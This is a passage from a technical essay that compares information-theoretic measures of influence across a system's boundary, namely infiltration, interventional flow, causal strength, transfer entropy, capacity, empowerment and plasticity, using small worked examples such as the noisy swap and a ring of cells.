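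Ignoring the arrow from X to Y means leaving the system as it is and predicting Y from Z alone. This forecast is p(y|z), which averages over the unseen X according to how often each value occurs with z. Cutting the arrow means replacing the X that Y receives with a random draw from p(x), regardless of z. The relative entropy between the system and the forecast that ignores the arrow is the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z), and the relative entropy between the system and its cut version is causal strength. Infiltration is therefore the relative entropy that results from ignoring the environment's arrows into the interior and the active boundary, which is why it equals the smallest error of any decision rule.

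Janzing and colleagues use a vaccine example to show the difference between ignoring an arrow and cutting it. X records whether a patient chooses to have the vaccine, Y whether the patient becomes infected, and Z the patient's age. Elderly people ask for the vaccine more often, and it fails more often for them. Ignoring the arrow from X to Y means predicting infection from age while patients still make their own choices, whereas cutting it means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention.

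For example, suppose half the patients are old, and 90% of the old and 10% of the young choose the vaccine. It fully protects the young and does nothing for the old, and half of all unprotected people become infected. Among the young, 45% become infected when people choose for themselves, and 25% would if the same number of doses were assigned at random. Among the old, the rate is 50% either way. Ignoring the arrow from vaccination to infection gives a strength of 0.046 bits per patient, and cutting it gives 0.114. The first number is small because few young people choose the vaccine, so a forecaster who knows a patient's age loses little by not knowing the choice. Cutting the arrow makes a larger difference because half the young, rather than one in ten, then get the vaccine.

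Janzing and colleagues proved that the gap between the two costs is itself a relative entropy. Multiplying and dividing by p(y|z) inside the logarithm of the causal strength formula splits it into

C(X→Y) = I(X;Y|Z) + average D( p(y|z) ‖ p_cut(y|z) )

where the average runs over the values of Z. The second term is never negative, so conditional mutual information never overstates causal strength, and P3 follows at once. If X and Z are independent, the values of X that accompany z are just X's usual values. Ignoring and cutting then give the same prediction, and the second term vanishes. In the vaccine example the correction is 0.068 bits. For the XOR of a bit and its faulty copy it is 0.531 bits, which with the 0.469 bits of conditional mutual information makes 1 bit. When the copy is perfect, the correction is the whole strength.

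That last case also shows that the converse of P0 is false. The XOR of a bit and its perfect copy is always 0, so the statistics fit a graph without the arrow from X, but that arrow has a strength of 1 bit. Calculating this strength requires knowing the gate's output for unequal inputs, which never occur in the undisturbed system.

For linear systems with Gaussian noise the formula is simple. If X is Y's only cause and produces a fraction r of Y's variance, the strength is

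C(X→Y) = −½ log₂(1 − r)

A source that produces three quarters of the variance has a strength of 1 bit. As this fraction r approaches 1, the strength grows without limit, since a perfect copy of a continuous quantity carries infinitely many bits. With several independent causes, r is X's share of the variance that remains once the others are known. If X, Z and the noise each contribute a third of Y's variance, X produces half of the variance that remains once Z is known, so its strength is 0.5 bits. The single-cause formula, which uses X's share of the total variance, would give 0.29 bits.

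### Causal strength at a boundary

For an inward crossing, the source is the present environment, the other causes are the present V, A and P, and the target is the next V and A together. Cutting the environment's arrows to V and A leaves its arrow to P intact, so perception continues as before. Causal strength does not require holding any variable fixed, whereas interventional flow over several steps has to impose P to exclude perception, which disables the proper channel.

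The strengths of arrows that point to different targets add up. If the next V and A at each step count as one target, the strength of all the inward arrows over a period is the sum of the one-step strengths.

In this setting, causal strength combines parts of infiltration and interventional flow. Each of the three scores measures the relative entropy of the probabilities of the next V and A, given the full present state, from a benchmark that leaves out the environment's present value.

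| Score | How it weights the present states | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | As they occur | Forecast by someone who knows V, A and P |
| Interventional flow | As if E were independent of V, A and P | Average response to E's overall distribution |
| Causal strength | As they occur | Average response to E's overall distribution |

Infiltration, the flow and causal strength are equal when the environment is independent of the system's present state. For the permanent coin, causal strength is 1 bit, the same as the flow. In the earlier example, where E can be 1 only when P is 1 and the hole opens only when P is 1, infiltration is 0.5 bits, the flow is 0.41 and causal strength is 0.60. The flow breaks P3 here because it gives weight to states that never occur, such as E being 1 while P is 0, and too little weight to the states in which the hole carries a 1.

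### Criticism

*Direct and Indirect Effects* argues that causal strength can't measure a total effect. A contraceptive pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can also cause thrombosis. If the two effects cancelled exactly, any sensible measure of the total effect would be zero. But under P4, a set of arrows can have zero strength only if each of its arrows does, so the strength of all the arrows involved would be positive.

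This seems to be an advantage at a boundary. Suppose the environment's bit reaches the interior through both a hole and the passive boundary, and the interior takes the XOR of the two copies. The environment's total effect is zero, but causal strength still detects the open hole.

A second objection in *Direct and Indirect Effects* is that causal strength doesn't answer any clear causal question, such as how much Y would change if someone changed X from one value to another. In its lottery example, winning has a large effect on a person's spending, but an information measure averages over winners and losers. If one person in a million wins, the mutual information between winning and spending can't exceed about 0.00002 bits. Interventional flow has the same property, so both measures would give a tiny score to a catastrophic but very rare boundary breach.

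Other researchers have also pointed out that an average hides when the influence occurs. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) says that causal strength can handle processes that their own past predicts but does not cause, but that it doesn't show how influence differs between realisations. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which concerns agents that learn by trial and error, calculates the influence of an agent's action separately for each state. If the agent chooses its actions without regard to the state, the average of this score is the causal strength. For the hole that lets in 1 bit at one step in a hundred, such a score would be 1 bit while the hole is open and 0 otherwise.

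According to Ay, the revised measure described in the previous section satisfies the postulates of Janzing and colleagues and obeys a chain rule. But it doesn't agree with causal strength. For the XOR of a bit and its perfect copy, Ay's measure is 0 for the arrow from X, because the output never varies, while causal strength is 1 bit. So the postulates rule out several measures without singling out one, and the choice between Ay's measure and causal strength depends on what the score is for. For finding out whether a wire is there and does something, 1 bit is the more useful answer.

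### Inherited information and later measures

Under P2, the strength of an arrow doesn't depend on where its source got its information. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* defines a measure that does depend on this. In its example, three people write a document in turn, each adding a section and passing on the whole text. The second writer's influence on the final document, in the sense of Janzing's earlier work, covers the first two sections, since the second writer could have changed either. The second writer's *intrinsic* contribution is only the section they wrote.

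To calculate a variable's intrinsic contribution, one first writes the target as a function of the noise terms, the part of each variable that its direct causes don't determine. The contribution is the drop in uncertainty about the target when an observer learns that variable's noise term. This drop depends on which other noise terms the observer already knows, so the Shapley value averages it over all the orders in which the observer could learn them. The contributions then add up to the target's entropy.

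Causal strengths need not add up to such a total. If Y is the XOR of two independent fair coins, each arrow has a strength of 1 bit, although Y has only 1 bit of entropy. The intrinsic contributions are half a bit each.

The difference matters when the environment returns the system's own output. Suppose the environment copies the system's last action, a coin toss, and sends it back to the interior through a hole in the boundary. The arrow through the hole has a causal strength of 1 bit, but the environment's intrinsic contribution is 0 because it added no information of its own. Causal strength is therefore the better test of whether the boundary is intact, while intrinsic contribution better measures how much of what the interior holds originated outside.

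Intrinsic contribution also detects influence that causal strength can miss. Suppose a hole lets in a message after a random key has either flipped each bit or left it alone. If the graph contains only the message and the result, the two are independent and P1 sets the strength to 0. If the graph also contains the key, the strength is 1 bit. The intrinsic contribution of the message is half a bit in both cases. Calculating it requires knowing the exact functions that produce each variable, because the same probabilities would arise if the result were a coin toss unrelated to the message, and the intrinsic contribution would then be 0.

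Researchers now use both quantities. The software package *DoWhy-GCM* (2022) offers arrow strength and intrinsic influence as separate functions. In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) extend intrinsic contributions to explain the outputs of trained neural networks. They criticise Janzing's work for not giving a general way to estimate the contributions or establishing when data determine them. In the river-flow study, for instance, Janzing and colleagues took the causal structure from common sense and set every coefficient to 1.

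*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) departs from causal strength at P1, because it weights an arrow by effective information. This is how much the target's distribution depends on the source's value when an experimenter makes every value equally likely. If a binary source is 1 only one time in a hundred and the target copies it perfectly, the arrow has a causal strength of 0.081 bits and an effective information of 1 bit.

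## What do the measures say about the same small systems?

Infiltration, interventional flow and causal strength differ only in how they weight the present states and in the benchmark they use, so a single formula covers all three. Applying this formula to the same two-bit systems shows the source of each disagreement between the measures.

### One formula for the one-step scores

Let x be the environment's present state Eₜ, let z be the rest of the present state (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ), and let y be the next interior and active boundary (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁). Then each score has the form

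score = Σ w(x,z) p(y|x,z) log₂ [ p(y|x,z) / Σ b(x′|z) p(y|x′,z) ]

where the outer sum runs over x, y and z and the inner one over x′. The weight w(x,z) is how much each present state counts. The guess b(x′|z) is what a forecaster who sees z, but not the environment, assumes about the environment. The scores fill these slots as follows:

- Infiltration: w = p(x,z) and b = p(x′|z)
- Interventional flow: w = p(x) p(z) and b = p(x′)
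- Causal strength: w = p(x,z) and b = p(x′)

The remaining combination, w = p(x) p(z) with b = p(x′|z), would be useless as a score. Suppose P shows the environment's permanent coin and V copies the coin through a hole. A forecaster who sees heads in P is certain that V will show heads next. But the weights also include the state where P shows heads and the coin shows tails, which never occurs. In that state V would show tails next, which the forecast gives a probability of zero, so the score is infinite.

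The formula assumes, as Critch's graph does, that no arrow runs between variables at the same moment. Otherwise, calculating the flow would require p(x|do(z)) in place of p(x).

It also treats the next V and A as a single node, and causal strength depends on that choice. Janzing and colleagues note that one fair bit copied by n separate targets exerts n bits of causal strength. If a hole passes the same fresh toss to both V and A, the causal strength is therefore 2 bits when they count as separate targets and 1 bit when they count as one, while infiltration is 1 bit.

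The environment also counts as a single node, which has the same effect as letting the attackers coordinate. If the environment contains two bits that are always equal, and the interior's next bit records whether they differ, all three scores are 0. With separate attackers, causal strength would be 1 bit.

### Infiltration never exceeds causal strength

Janzing and colleagues write causal strength as the sum of conditional mutual information, which here is infiltration, and a correction that is never negative. So infiltration can't exceed causal strength, and the two are equal exactly when the forecasts used to compute them agree for every z that occurs.

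An upper limit on a hole's causal strength is therefore also an upper limit on infiltration through it, but causal strength can be high even when infiltration is low.

Interventional flow has no fixed place in this order. For the hole that opens only when P is 1, it was the lowest of the three scores. Flow and causal strength use the same forecast and differ only in their weights, so they are equal when the environment is independent of z or when the true response is equally far from the forecast in every state.

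### Four systems of two bits

In the next four systems, A and P are empty. Each side is a single bit, z is Vₜ, y is Vₜ₊₁, and any influence of the environment on the interior passes through a hole. The last column of the table gives transfer entropy from E to V, conditioned on V's whole past. Directed information per step converges to the same values because neither side affects the other within the same time step.

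| System | Infiltration | Interventional flow | Causal strength | Transfer entropy, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. V copies a fresh coin toss in E with 10% error | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2. V and E copy each other with 10% error | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.211 |
| 2. The same, with 1% error | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.060 |
| 3. V and E copy each other perfectly and started equal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
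| 4. V and E are always equal; V copies E if they agree and otherwise tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0.311 | 0.415 | 0 |

In the first system, the interior's present bit carries no information about the new toss, so every forecast gives heads and tails equal odds and every score is 0.531 bits, as on Bob's telephone line.

The measures also agree without copying. If the interior's next bit is the exclusive-or of its present bit and the fresh toss, every score in the table is 1 bit. James and colleagues used this system in their synergy objection to transfer entropy, and conjectured that directed information and Ay and Polani's flow have the same fault. The example supports their conjecture and shows that causal strength has the fault too. Intervening makes no difference here because it changes how a score treats correlation between the inputs, and these inputs are uncorrelated.

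### The noisy swap

The second system is the faulty swap that Janzing and colleagues used to criticize transfer entropy. Each bit copies the other at every step, and each copy is wrong with probability ε. The table gives values for the stationary state, after the errors have removed any initial relation between the two bits.

The interior and the environment swap bits at every step, and each bit has a chance ε of being copied wrongly. Neither bit affects the other, so at any moment the two are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The three one-step scores therefore all equal 1 − h(ε), where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε.

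Transfer entropy has a lower value because its forecaster remembers the interior's past. The environment's present bit is a copy of what the interior held one step ago. That old bit passes through two noisy copies on its way back, and the returned bit differs from it with probability 2ε(1−ε), which is 0.18 at 10% error. So transfer entropy is

h(2ε(1−ε)) − h(ε)

or 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. The other 0.320 bits that cross the hole are information the interior sent out itself. The only thing the environment adds is the error in its own copying, which amounts to 0.469 bits of uncertainty per step, of which 0.211 bits reach the interior.

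A more accurate wire can therefore have a lower transfer entropy. As the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the amount of information crossing rises from 0.531 to 0.919 bits, while transfer entropy falls from 0.211 to 0.060 bits. Transfer entropy peaks at about 0.214 bits when roughly 12% of the copies are wrong, and is zero both for perfect copies and for pure noise. In Ay's version of the problem, both bits usually take the opposite of the source's last value. A one-step score is also zero at both extremes there, because the target's present bit partly reveals the source's.

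In the noisy swap, transfer entropy is 0.531 bits with a one-step window on the interior and 0.211 bits with a two-step window. Tsur and colleagues say that transfer entropy with limited windows captures the entire dependence when the target's next value depends only on the values inside those windows. The noisy swap seems to meet this condition with one-step windows, since the interior copies only the environment's present bit. Transfer entropy still changes with window length because the condition ensures only that the forecast using the environment is as good as possible. The forecast without the environment improves once the window reaches back to the bit that the environment is about to return.

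Infiltration uses a one-step window, so the noisy swap is an objection to scores with a long memory and not to Critch's.

### The same wire with a correlated start

The third system is the swap without errors, as in Ay and Polani's original example. Janzing and colleagues start it with two zeros or two ones, at even odds, so neither bit ever changes. Infiltration is now also zero, as it was for the permanent coin, while the flow and causal strength stay at 1 bit.

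The two zeros in this row of the table have different causes. If the perfect swap starts with two independent bits instead, infiltration is 1 bit at every step. Transfer entropy is 1 bit at the first step and zero after that, because every bit that arrives later is one the interior has already held. So perfect copying alone makes transfer entropy zero after the first step, but infiltration is zero only if the bits are also correlated.

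Errors remove that correlation gradually. Suppose the bits start equal and 1% of copies are wrong. Infiltration is 0 at the first step, although the same wire gives 0.919 bits in the stationary state. It rises to about 0.11 bits at the second step, 0.58 after ten steps of copying and 0.91 after fifty. The flow and causal strength are 0.919 bits from the start. An observer who watched infiltration rise might conclude that the boundary was failing, when only the relation between the two sides had changed.

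### When the mechanism depends on both bits

In the fourth system, a coin toss permanently sets the environment's bit, and the interior starts with the same value. The interior copies the environment when the two agree, and would toss a fair coin if they disagreed. They never disagree, so both bits keep their value forever, as in the third system. No recording could distinguish the two systems, and the observational scores are zero for both.

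The mechanism adapts one that Ay and Polani used to show that the second input can limit the source's control. Suppose the interior holds 0. If the environment also holds 0, the next value is certainly 0. If the environment held 1 instead, the next value would be 0 half the time. Weighting the two environment values equally gives 0 a probability of ¾. Causal strength counts only states that occur, so it is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits.

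Half the weight in interventional flow is on the states in which the bits disagree. In those states the response is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its relative entropy from the forecast is only 0.208 bits. Averaging this with the 0.415 bits for the states in which the bits agree gives 0.311 bits.

If the interior instead copies the environment when they disagree and tosses a fair coin when they agree, the order of causal strength and the flow reverses. At a step where the two are certain to be equal, the interior tosses the coin, and causal strength is 0.208 bits. The flow is still 0.311 bits, because it weights the four combinations of bits equally, whichever of them occur. Infiltration is still 0. Causal strength therefore measures the wire's effect in the states the system visits, while the flow also counts its effect in states the system never visits.

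When the variables have more than two values, causal strength can even be zero for a wire that has an effect. Suppose the interior and the environment permanently hold the same value, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal odds, and the active boundary's next bit is a fair coin. If the environment were instead set to the value after the interior's in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0, the bit would be 1 a quarter of the time, and if it were set to the value before, three quarters of the time. Averaged over the environment's three values, the bit is still a fair coin, as in the undisturbed system, so causal strength and infiltration are both 0, but the flow is 0.126 bits. A test for any possible influence would have to examine each setting of the environment separately.

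### The Gaussian swap

Janzing and colleagues also described a continuous version of the swap. Each side's next value is √(1−ε²) times the other side's present value, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance ε². Every value then has variance 1, and the other side accounts for a fraction 1−ε² of it. The formula for a single Gaussian cause gives a causal strength of log₂(1/ε), which is 1 bit at ε = 0.5, 3.32 bits at ε = 0.1 and 6.64 bits at ε = 0.01. It grows without limit as the noise disappears.

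In the stationary state the two sides' present values are independent, as in the binary version, so infiltration and interventional flow have the same value as causal strength. Transfer entropy with the whole history is

½ log₂(2 − ε²)

which is 0.40 bits at ε = 0.5 and 0.496 bits at ε = 0.1, and never exceeds half a bit.

The limit arises because an observer who remembers what the interior sent out doesn't know the noise that the environment added to it. That noise returns to the interior as an unknown signal, obscured by fresh noise of almost the same size. However small both are, a Gaussian channel with equal signal and noise carries half a bit. In the binary swap, errors on the way out become rarer instead of smaller, so there is less and less to learn and transfer entropy falls to zero.

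Exact continuous influences normally get infinite scores. *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) studies the one-step transfer entropy I(Vₜ₊₁; Uₜ | Vₜ) from a source U to a target V. With the environment as U, this is infiltration with A and P empty. When Vₜ₊₁ is an exact function of Uₜ and Vₜ, the score is zero if Vₜ alone determines Vₜ₊₁, and infinite if Vₜ leaves a continuous range of possible values for Vₜ₊₁.

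The score then shows whether there is an influence but not how large it is. Bian and Bollt compare two rules for numbers between 0 and 1. One adds the source and the target and keeps the fractional part, while the other multiplies the sum by 100 before taking the fractional part. Both rules have an infinite score, even though the first gives a good prediction to someone who knows the inputs to only two decimal places and the second gives none.

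Adding noise makes such scores finite, but the result can depend only on the noise. Bian and Bollt prove that, for a rule that multiplies a uniformly distributed number by d and keeps the fractional part, uniform noise of amplitude ε gives a score of log₂(1/ε) bits, whatever d is. Causal strength in the Gaussian swap has the same form.

One proposal is to divide the range of each variable into equal cells and score the cell numbers instead of the exact values. With 300 cells, the rule that multiplies by 2 scores 7.23 bits and the rule that multiplies by 100 scores 1.58 bits. Halving the cell width adds 1 bit to each score, so a single score means little without the cell width. The difference of 5.64 bits between the two rules stays the same, so two holes measured on the same grid can be compared.

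## Should a score count what does cross, or what could cross?

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines both crossing scores as functions of φ, a probability distribution over histories of the world, so calculating either score requires choosing φ first.

One critic of the definition illustrated this with Lenia, a simulated world of smooth patterns that move and hold together. Some of these patterns, called gliders, survive disturbances and look like good examples of bounded systems. But if φ covers only histories in which a single glider crosses an otherwise empty world, so little happens that infiltration and exfiltration would be low for almost any division of the world, including divisions unrelated to the glider.

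The effect can be large, as in a ring of 100 cells where the content of each cell moves one place to the right at every step. The interior is cells 1 to 50, with A and P empty, so the boundary is an arbitrary cut that stops nothing. If the ring contains one glider that started in a random cell, infiltration is only 0.07 bits per step. An observer who sees the glider inside knows where it will be next, and an observer who sees an empty interior is unsure only whether the glider is about to enter. If the cut and the rule of motion stay the same but every cell starts with its own fair coin toss, an unknown bit enters at each step and infiltration is 1 bit per step.

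Measures based on intervention have the same problem. Interventional flow and causal strength are both 0.08 bits for the single glider, because they also use the environment's usual distribution.

The critic proposes deriving φ from stable mechanisms. If the world contains a gun that fires in random directions, histories in which the glider dodges bullets get a realistic weight. Histories that need an extremely precise starting state get almost none, because no mechanism would produce them. The critic would start with a causal model of the mechanisms and test the boundary by intervening, much as DeepMind (2022) proposed finding agents by experiment. That method defines an agent as a system that adapts its behaviour when the effects of its actions change.

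This works if the mechanisms erase the effect of the starting distribution. In the noisy swap with 1% error, infiltration settles at 0.919 bits whatever the starting distribution. The ring's mechanism only moves things around, so the starting distribution always matters, and the same mechanism can give 0.07 bits or 1 bit. Adding a gun only partly solves this. Suppose a gun just outside the ring's interior replaces whatever arrives there and sends in a bullet with a fixed probability at each step. Infiltration is 1 bit if the gun fires half the time but 0.011 bits if it fires once in a thousand steps, although the cut is equally open in both cases.

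The remedy therefore replaces the choice of φ with choices about which mechanisms to include and how often they act. These are easier to check against the world, but rare events still add almost nothing to the score.

### Factual and potential influence

Janzing and colleagues set the scale of causal strength by mutual information instead of channel capacity. They call the influence measured by mutual information *factual* and the influence measured by capacity *potential*. They prefer the factual kind because capacity is sensitive to inputs that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data.

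*Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (Gao, Kannan and colleagues, 2016) instead measures potential influence, or what could cross. In its example, an imagined city has very few smokers, but smoking inevitably leads to lung cancer. Smoking's factual influence on lung cancer there is small, but its potential influence is very high. The practical motivation came from genes, since a gene state that is rare in one dataset may be common under other biological conditions.

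They list five properties that a measure of potential influence should have, all of which capacity has. The measure should be zero exactly when the cause makes no difference. Processing a signal further should never increase the measure. For two separate channels, it should equal the sum of their individual values. It should depend only on the range of output distributions the cause can produce, and should never fall when that range widens. It should be highest when the cause can produce any output with certainty.

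Infiltration can be much smaller than capacity when a leak opens on only one input in a thousand. Suppose the environment takes each of 1,000 values equally often, and the interior's next bit is 1 if the environment holds one particular value, the key, and 0 otherwise. Infiltration is then 0.0114 bits per step, the entropy of a one-in-a-thousand event. The capacity is 1 bit per step, about 88 times as large, because if the environment held the key half the time, the interior's next bit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1.

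| How often the environment holds the key | Infiltration, bits per step |
|---|---|
| 1 step in 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1 step in 100 | 0.081 |
| 1 step in 10 | 0.469 |
| 1 step in 2 | 1 |

The gap between infiltration and capacity is wider if the key lets more through. If the hole passes a random 10-bit message when the key is present, and the interior receives a blank otherwise, infiltration is 0.021 bits and capacity is just over 10 bits.

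Gao and colleagues also consider a simpler measure that, like effective information, gives every input the same probability. It fails here because the 1,000 values are already equally likely, so the result is again 0.0114 bits. It counts 999 values with identical effects as 999 different inputs, which violates the fourth property.

Janzing and colleagues' concern about sparse data applies to this leak too. A recording of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of not containing the key, in which case both scores would be zero. An observer needs about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing the key at least once. Gao and colleagues prove that their estimate of capacity converges on the true value if the best input distribution uses no input more than some fixed multiple of its observed frequency. That multiple is 500 for the key, but if the key never occurs in the data, no multiple is large enough and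 the guarantee doesn't hold.

Which score is better seems to depend on how the inputs are chosen. If they come from weather or chance, past frequencies are a reasonable guide, and a leak of 0.0114 bits is small. If an intruder chooses them, past frequencies are a poor guide, because someone who finds the key can use it at every step. For the same reason, a password's security isn't judged by what happens when someone types an average string.

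### Empowerment

Research on artificial agents already had a measure of what could happen. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later perceptions:

Empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the agent's sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. An agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment.

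In their first experiment, an agent on an endless square grid can move to any of four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so its empowerment is the logarithm of that number, which is 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five. A fixed box nearby blocks some routes and can lower the five-step figure to 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can then choose where the box ends up as well. If the sensor doesn't register the pushable box, the figure is 5.93 bits again, because empowerment counts only the effects that an agent can perceive.

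Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a general goal for agents without a specific task, because it is good to keep one's options open. Their agent commits to its sequence of actions in advance. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, argue that this underestimates control when the environment is noisy or hostile, since a real agent would adjust its actions along the way. Their version measures the control an agent has by choosing among policies, which are rules for reacting to what happens. For example, suppose the sensor's final reading records whether the agent's last action matches a coin toss that the agent sees just before acting. A fixed sequence of actions gives the agent no control over the reading, but a policy gives it 1 bit. Similarly, an intruder may get through a boundary by reacting to it when no fixed sequence of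 inputs would work.

### Plasticity

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea in the opposite direction. It defines plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. A machine that acts the same way whatever it observes has no plasticity.

Massey's directed information compares two sequences of equal length from their first step, but a researcher may want to know how plastic an agent was during one particular period. Abel and colleagues therefore introduced *generalized directed information*, which works for any two intervals:

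I(X[a:b] → Y[c:d]) = Σᵢ I( X[a:min(b,i)] ; Yᵢ | X[1:a−1], Y[1:i−1] )

with i running from the larger of a and c up to d. X[a:b] means the values of X from step a to step b. The terms are like Massey's, except that X counts only from step a to step b and the observer also knows what X did before step a. Conditioning on X's earlier values matters because one of them might have determined both a later X and a later Y, which would make the later X look influential.

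If both intervals run from the first step to the last, the formula gives Massey's directed information. If the stretch of X begins after the stretch of Y has ended, it gives zero. In the two-step exchange between environment and interior, it gives single entries of the grid, such as 0.531 bits from E₁ to V₂ and 0.469 bits from E₂ to V₂.

With A for actions and O for observations, the two definitions are

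Empowerment = max over agents of I(A[a:b] → O[c:d])

Plasticity = max over environments of I(O[a:b] → A[c:d])

The researcher chooses the set of agents or environments over which to take the maximum. The formulas measure actual influence when there is a single agent and a single environment, and potential influence when the sets are larger.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof mostly swaps labels, because agent and environment are both functions that take the history so far and return the next symbol, and one side's actions are the other side's observations. For example, when Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. A player with more chips can place more bets, which gives that player more empowerment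 and the opponent more potential plasticity.

The second result puts the two in tension. By the conservation law, empowerment and plasticity over the same stretches of actions and observations add up to a conditional mutual information, which can't exceed the number of bits that either sequence can hold. With N actions, each from a set of size |A|, and M observations, each from a set of size |O|, this means

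empowerment + plasticity ≤ min( N log₂|A|, M log₂|O| )

In the printed theorem, the number of steps in an interval that includes both of its ends is given as b − a, but it should be b − a + 1. For one action and one observation, the printed limit would be 0 bits, although an agent that chooses its action by tossing a coin, in an environment that copies that action, has 1 bit of empowerment.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of n+1 rooms, each with a light and a lever. In room i, the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise the light is random. In the leftmost room the mouse has no control over the light and receives the most new information from it, while in the rightmost room it controls the light completely and learns nothing from it. But the leftmost room allows plasticity without guaranteeing it, since a mouse that ignores the lights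 has zero plasticity in every room.

We can use the noisy swap to quantify the tension between counting what does cross and counting what could. In this example, the environment copies the agent's latest action with 10% error, and the agent copies the latest observation with a separate error rate.

| Agent's error rate | Empowerment, bits per step | Plasticity, bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.469 |
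| 10% | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 50% (acts at random) | 0.531 | 0 |

The limit here is 1 bit per step, so an increase in one quantity can reduce the other even well below the limit. Both can also rise together. With perfect copying on both sides, both quantities are zero, so a 10% error on each side raises both. Hadi (2026), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, reports a talk in which Abel similarly said that an agent with little of either can gain one without losing the other, and that a sacrifice becomes unavoidable only near the limit. According to Hadi, Abel was also cautious about reading these quantities as causal influence in the interventionist sense.

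Like infiltration, actual plasticity is zero when the environment leaves nothing uncertain. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, where each observation follows from the history. They explain that such an environment could not have turned out otherwise, so the agent had nothing to react to.

### Proper channels and holes

An agent's observations are its passive boundary and its actions are its active boundary, so plasticity and empowerment measure the information that passes through observation and action. Infiltration and exfiltration leave this information out. In the original four-bit system, where each toss travels from E to P to V to A, plasticity is 1 bit per step and infiltration is 0. An organism with no plasticity couldn't respond to anything it perceived, so high plasticity doesn't indicate a damaged boundary.

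A low value doesn't show that the boundary is intact either, and plasticity can't show which route a signal took. Suppose V copies E directly through a hole, while P still copies E but no longer affects anything. P and V receive each toss at the same time, and A repeats it one step later, so P still predicts A perfectly. Plasticity stays at 1 bit per step, while infiltration rises from 0 to 1 bit. Abel and colleagues' model rules this case out, because their agent responds only to past actions and observations.

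### Capacity versions of the crossing scores

A capacity version of infiltration keeps the mechanism as it is and replaces the environment's usual distribution with the one that gets the most across. For a given present state of the system,

C_in(v,a,p) = max over q(e) of I(E; V′,A′ | v,a,p)

where q(e) is any distribution over the environment's states, and V′ and A′ are the next interior and active boundary. The outward version varies the interior instead:

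C_out(a,p,e) = max over q(v) of I(V; P′,E′ | a,p,e)

By analogy with the mirror result, C_in is the environment's one-step empowerment over the interior and active boundary, counting only routes that avoid the passive boundary.

Infiltration at any step is at most the average of C_in over the system's usual states, because C_in is a maximum over possible distributions of the environment, including the actual one. The same bound holds for interventional flow. If the environment may take any state, C_in is 1 bit for the permanent coin, for the key, and for the cut in the ring, however the ring started.

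Causal strength has no such limit, so it can exceed the amount of information that a hole could carry. Suppose the interior holds a lock and the environment a key, both set once to the same value, chosen at random from 1,000, and the interior's next bit is 1 if they match. C_in is 1 bit and infiltration is 0, but causal strength is 9.97 bits, because cutting the arrow would reduce the probability of a match from 1 to 1 in 1,000.

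Infiltration is the smallest average error of any decision rule, and an identity that Gao and colleagues use in their proofs shows that capacity is the smallest *worst-case* error:

C_in(v,a,p) = min over r of max over e of D( Pr(v′,a′ | v,a,p,e) ‖ r(v′,a′ | v,a,p) )

For the leak that opens on one input in a thousand, a rule that gives a 1 a probability of 0.001 at each step has an average error of 0.0114 bits, but an error of 9.97 bits when the key arrives. A rule that gives 0 and 1 equal probability has an error of 1 bit whatever the environment does, and no rule has a smaller worst-case error.

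These formulas give one number for each state of the system, and a single score has to combine them. If a hole opens only when P is 1, which is half the time, the average capacity is 0.5 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. Since the environment largely controls P, an intruder could often set P first and then use the hole, which is a reason to take the maximum over p.

The main weakness of capacity is that, with unrestricted inputs, almost nothing scores well as a boundary. For any glider, some arrangement of the surrounding world would destroy it, and a bullet gets through skin. Scoring in the empty world has the opposite problem, because almost any division looks like a boundary there. One compromise is to take the maximum over a chosen set of environments, as plasticity does. Abel and colleagues propose generating that set by listing the interventions that could change a baseline environment.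 Studies of learning systems already do this when they shuffle labels or switch an agent between games. Enlarging the set can never lower the score. A researcher would still need to know which mechanisms are possible, as in the critic's remedy, but not how often each one acts.

With continuous variables, capacity can be infinite unless the input is restricted. Gao and colleagues limit the average squared size of the input, and in practice they take that limit from the data, so the observed distribution still affects the result. If a hole adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 to the environment's signal, the capacity is 0.5 bits with a limit of 1 and 3.33 bits with a limit of 100.

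### The cost of computing them

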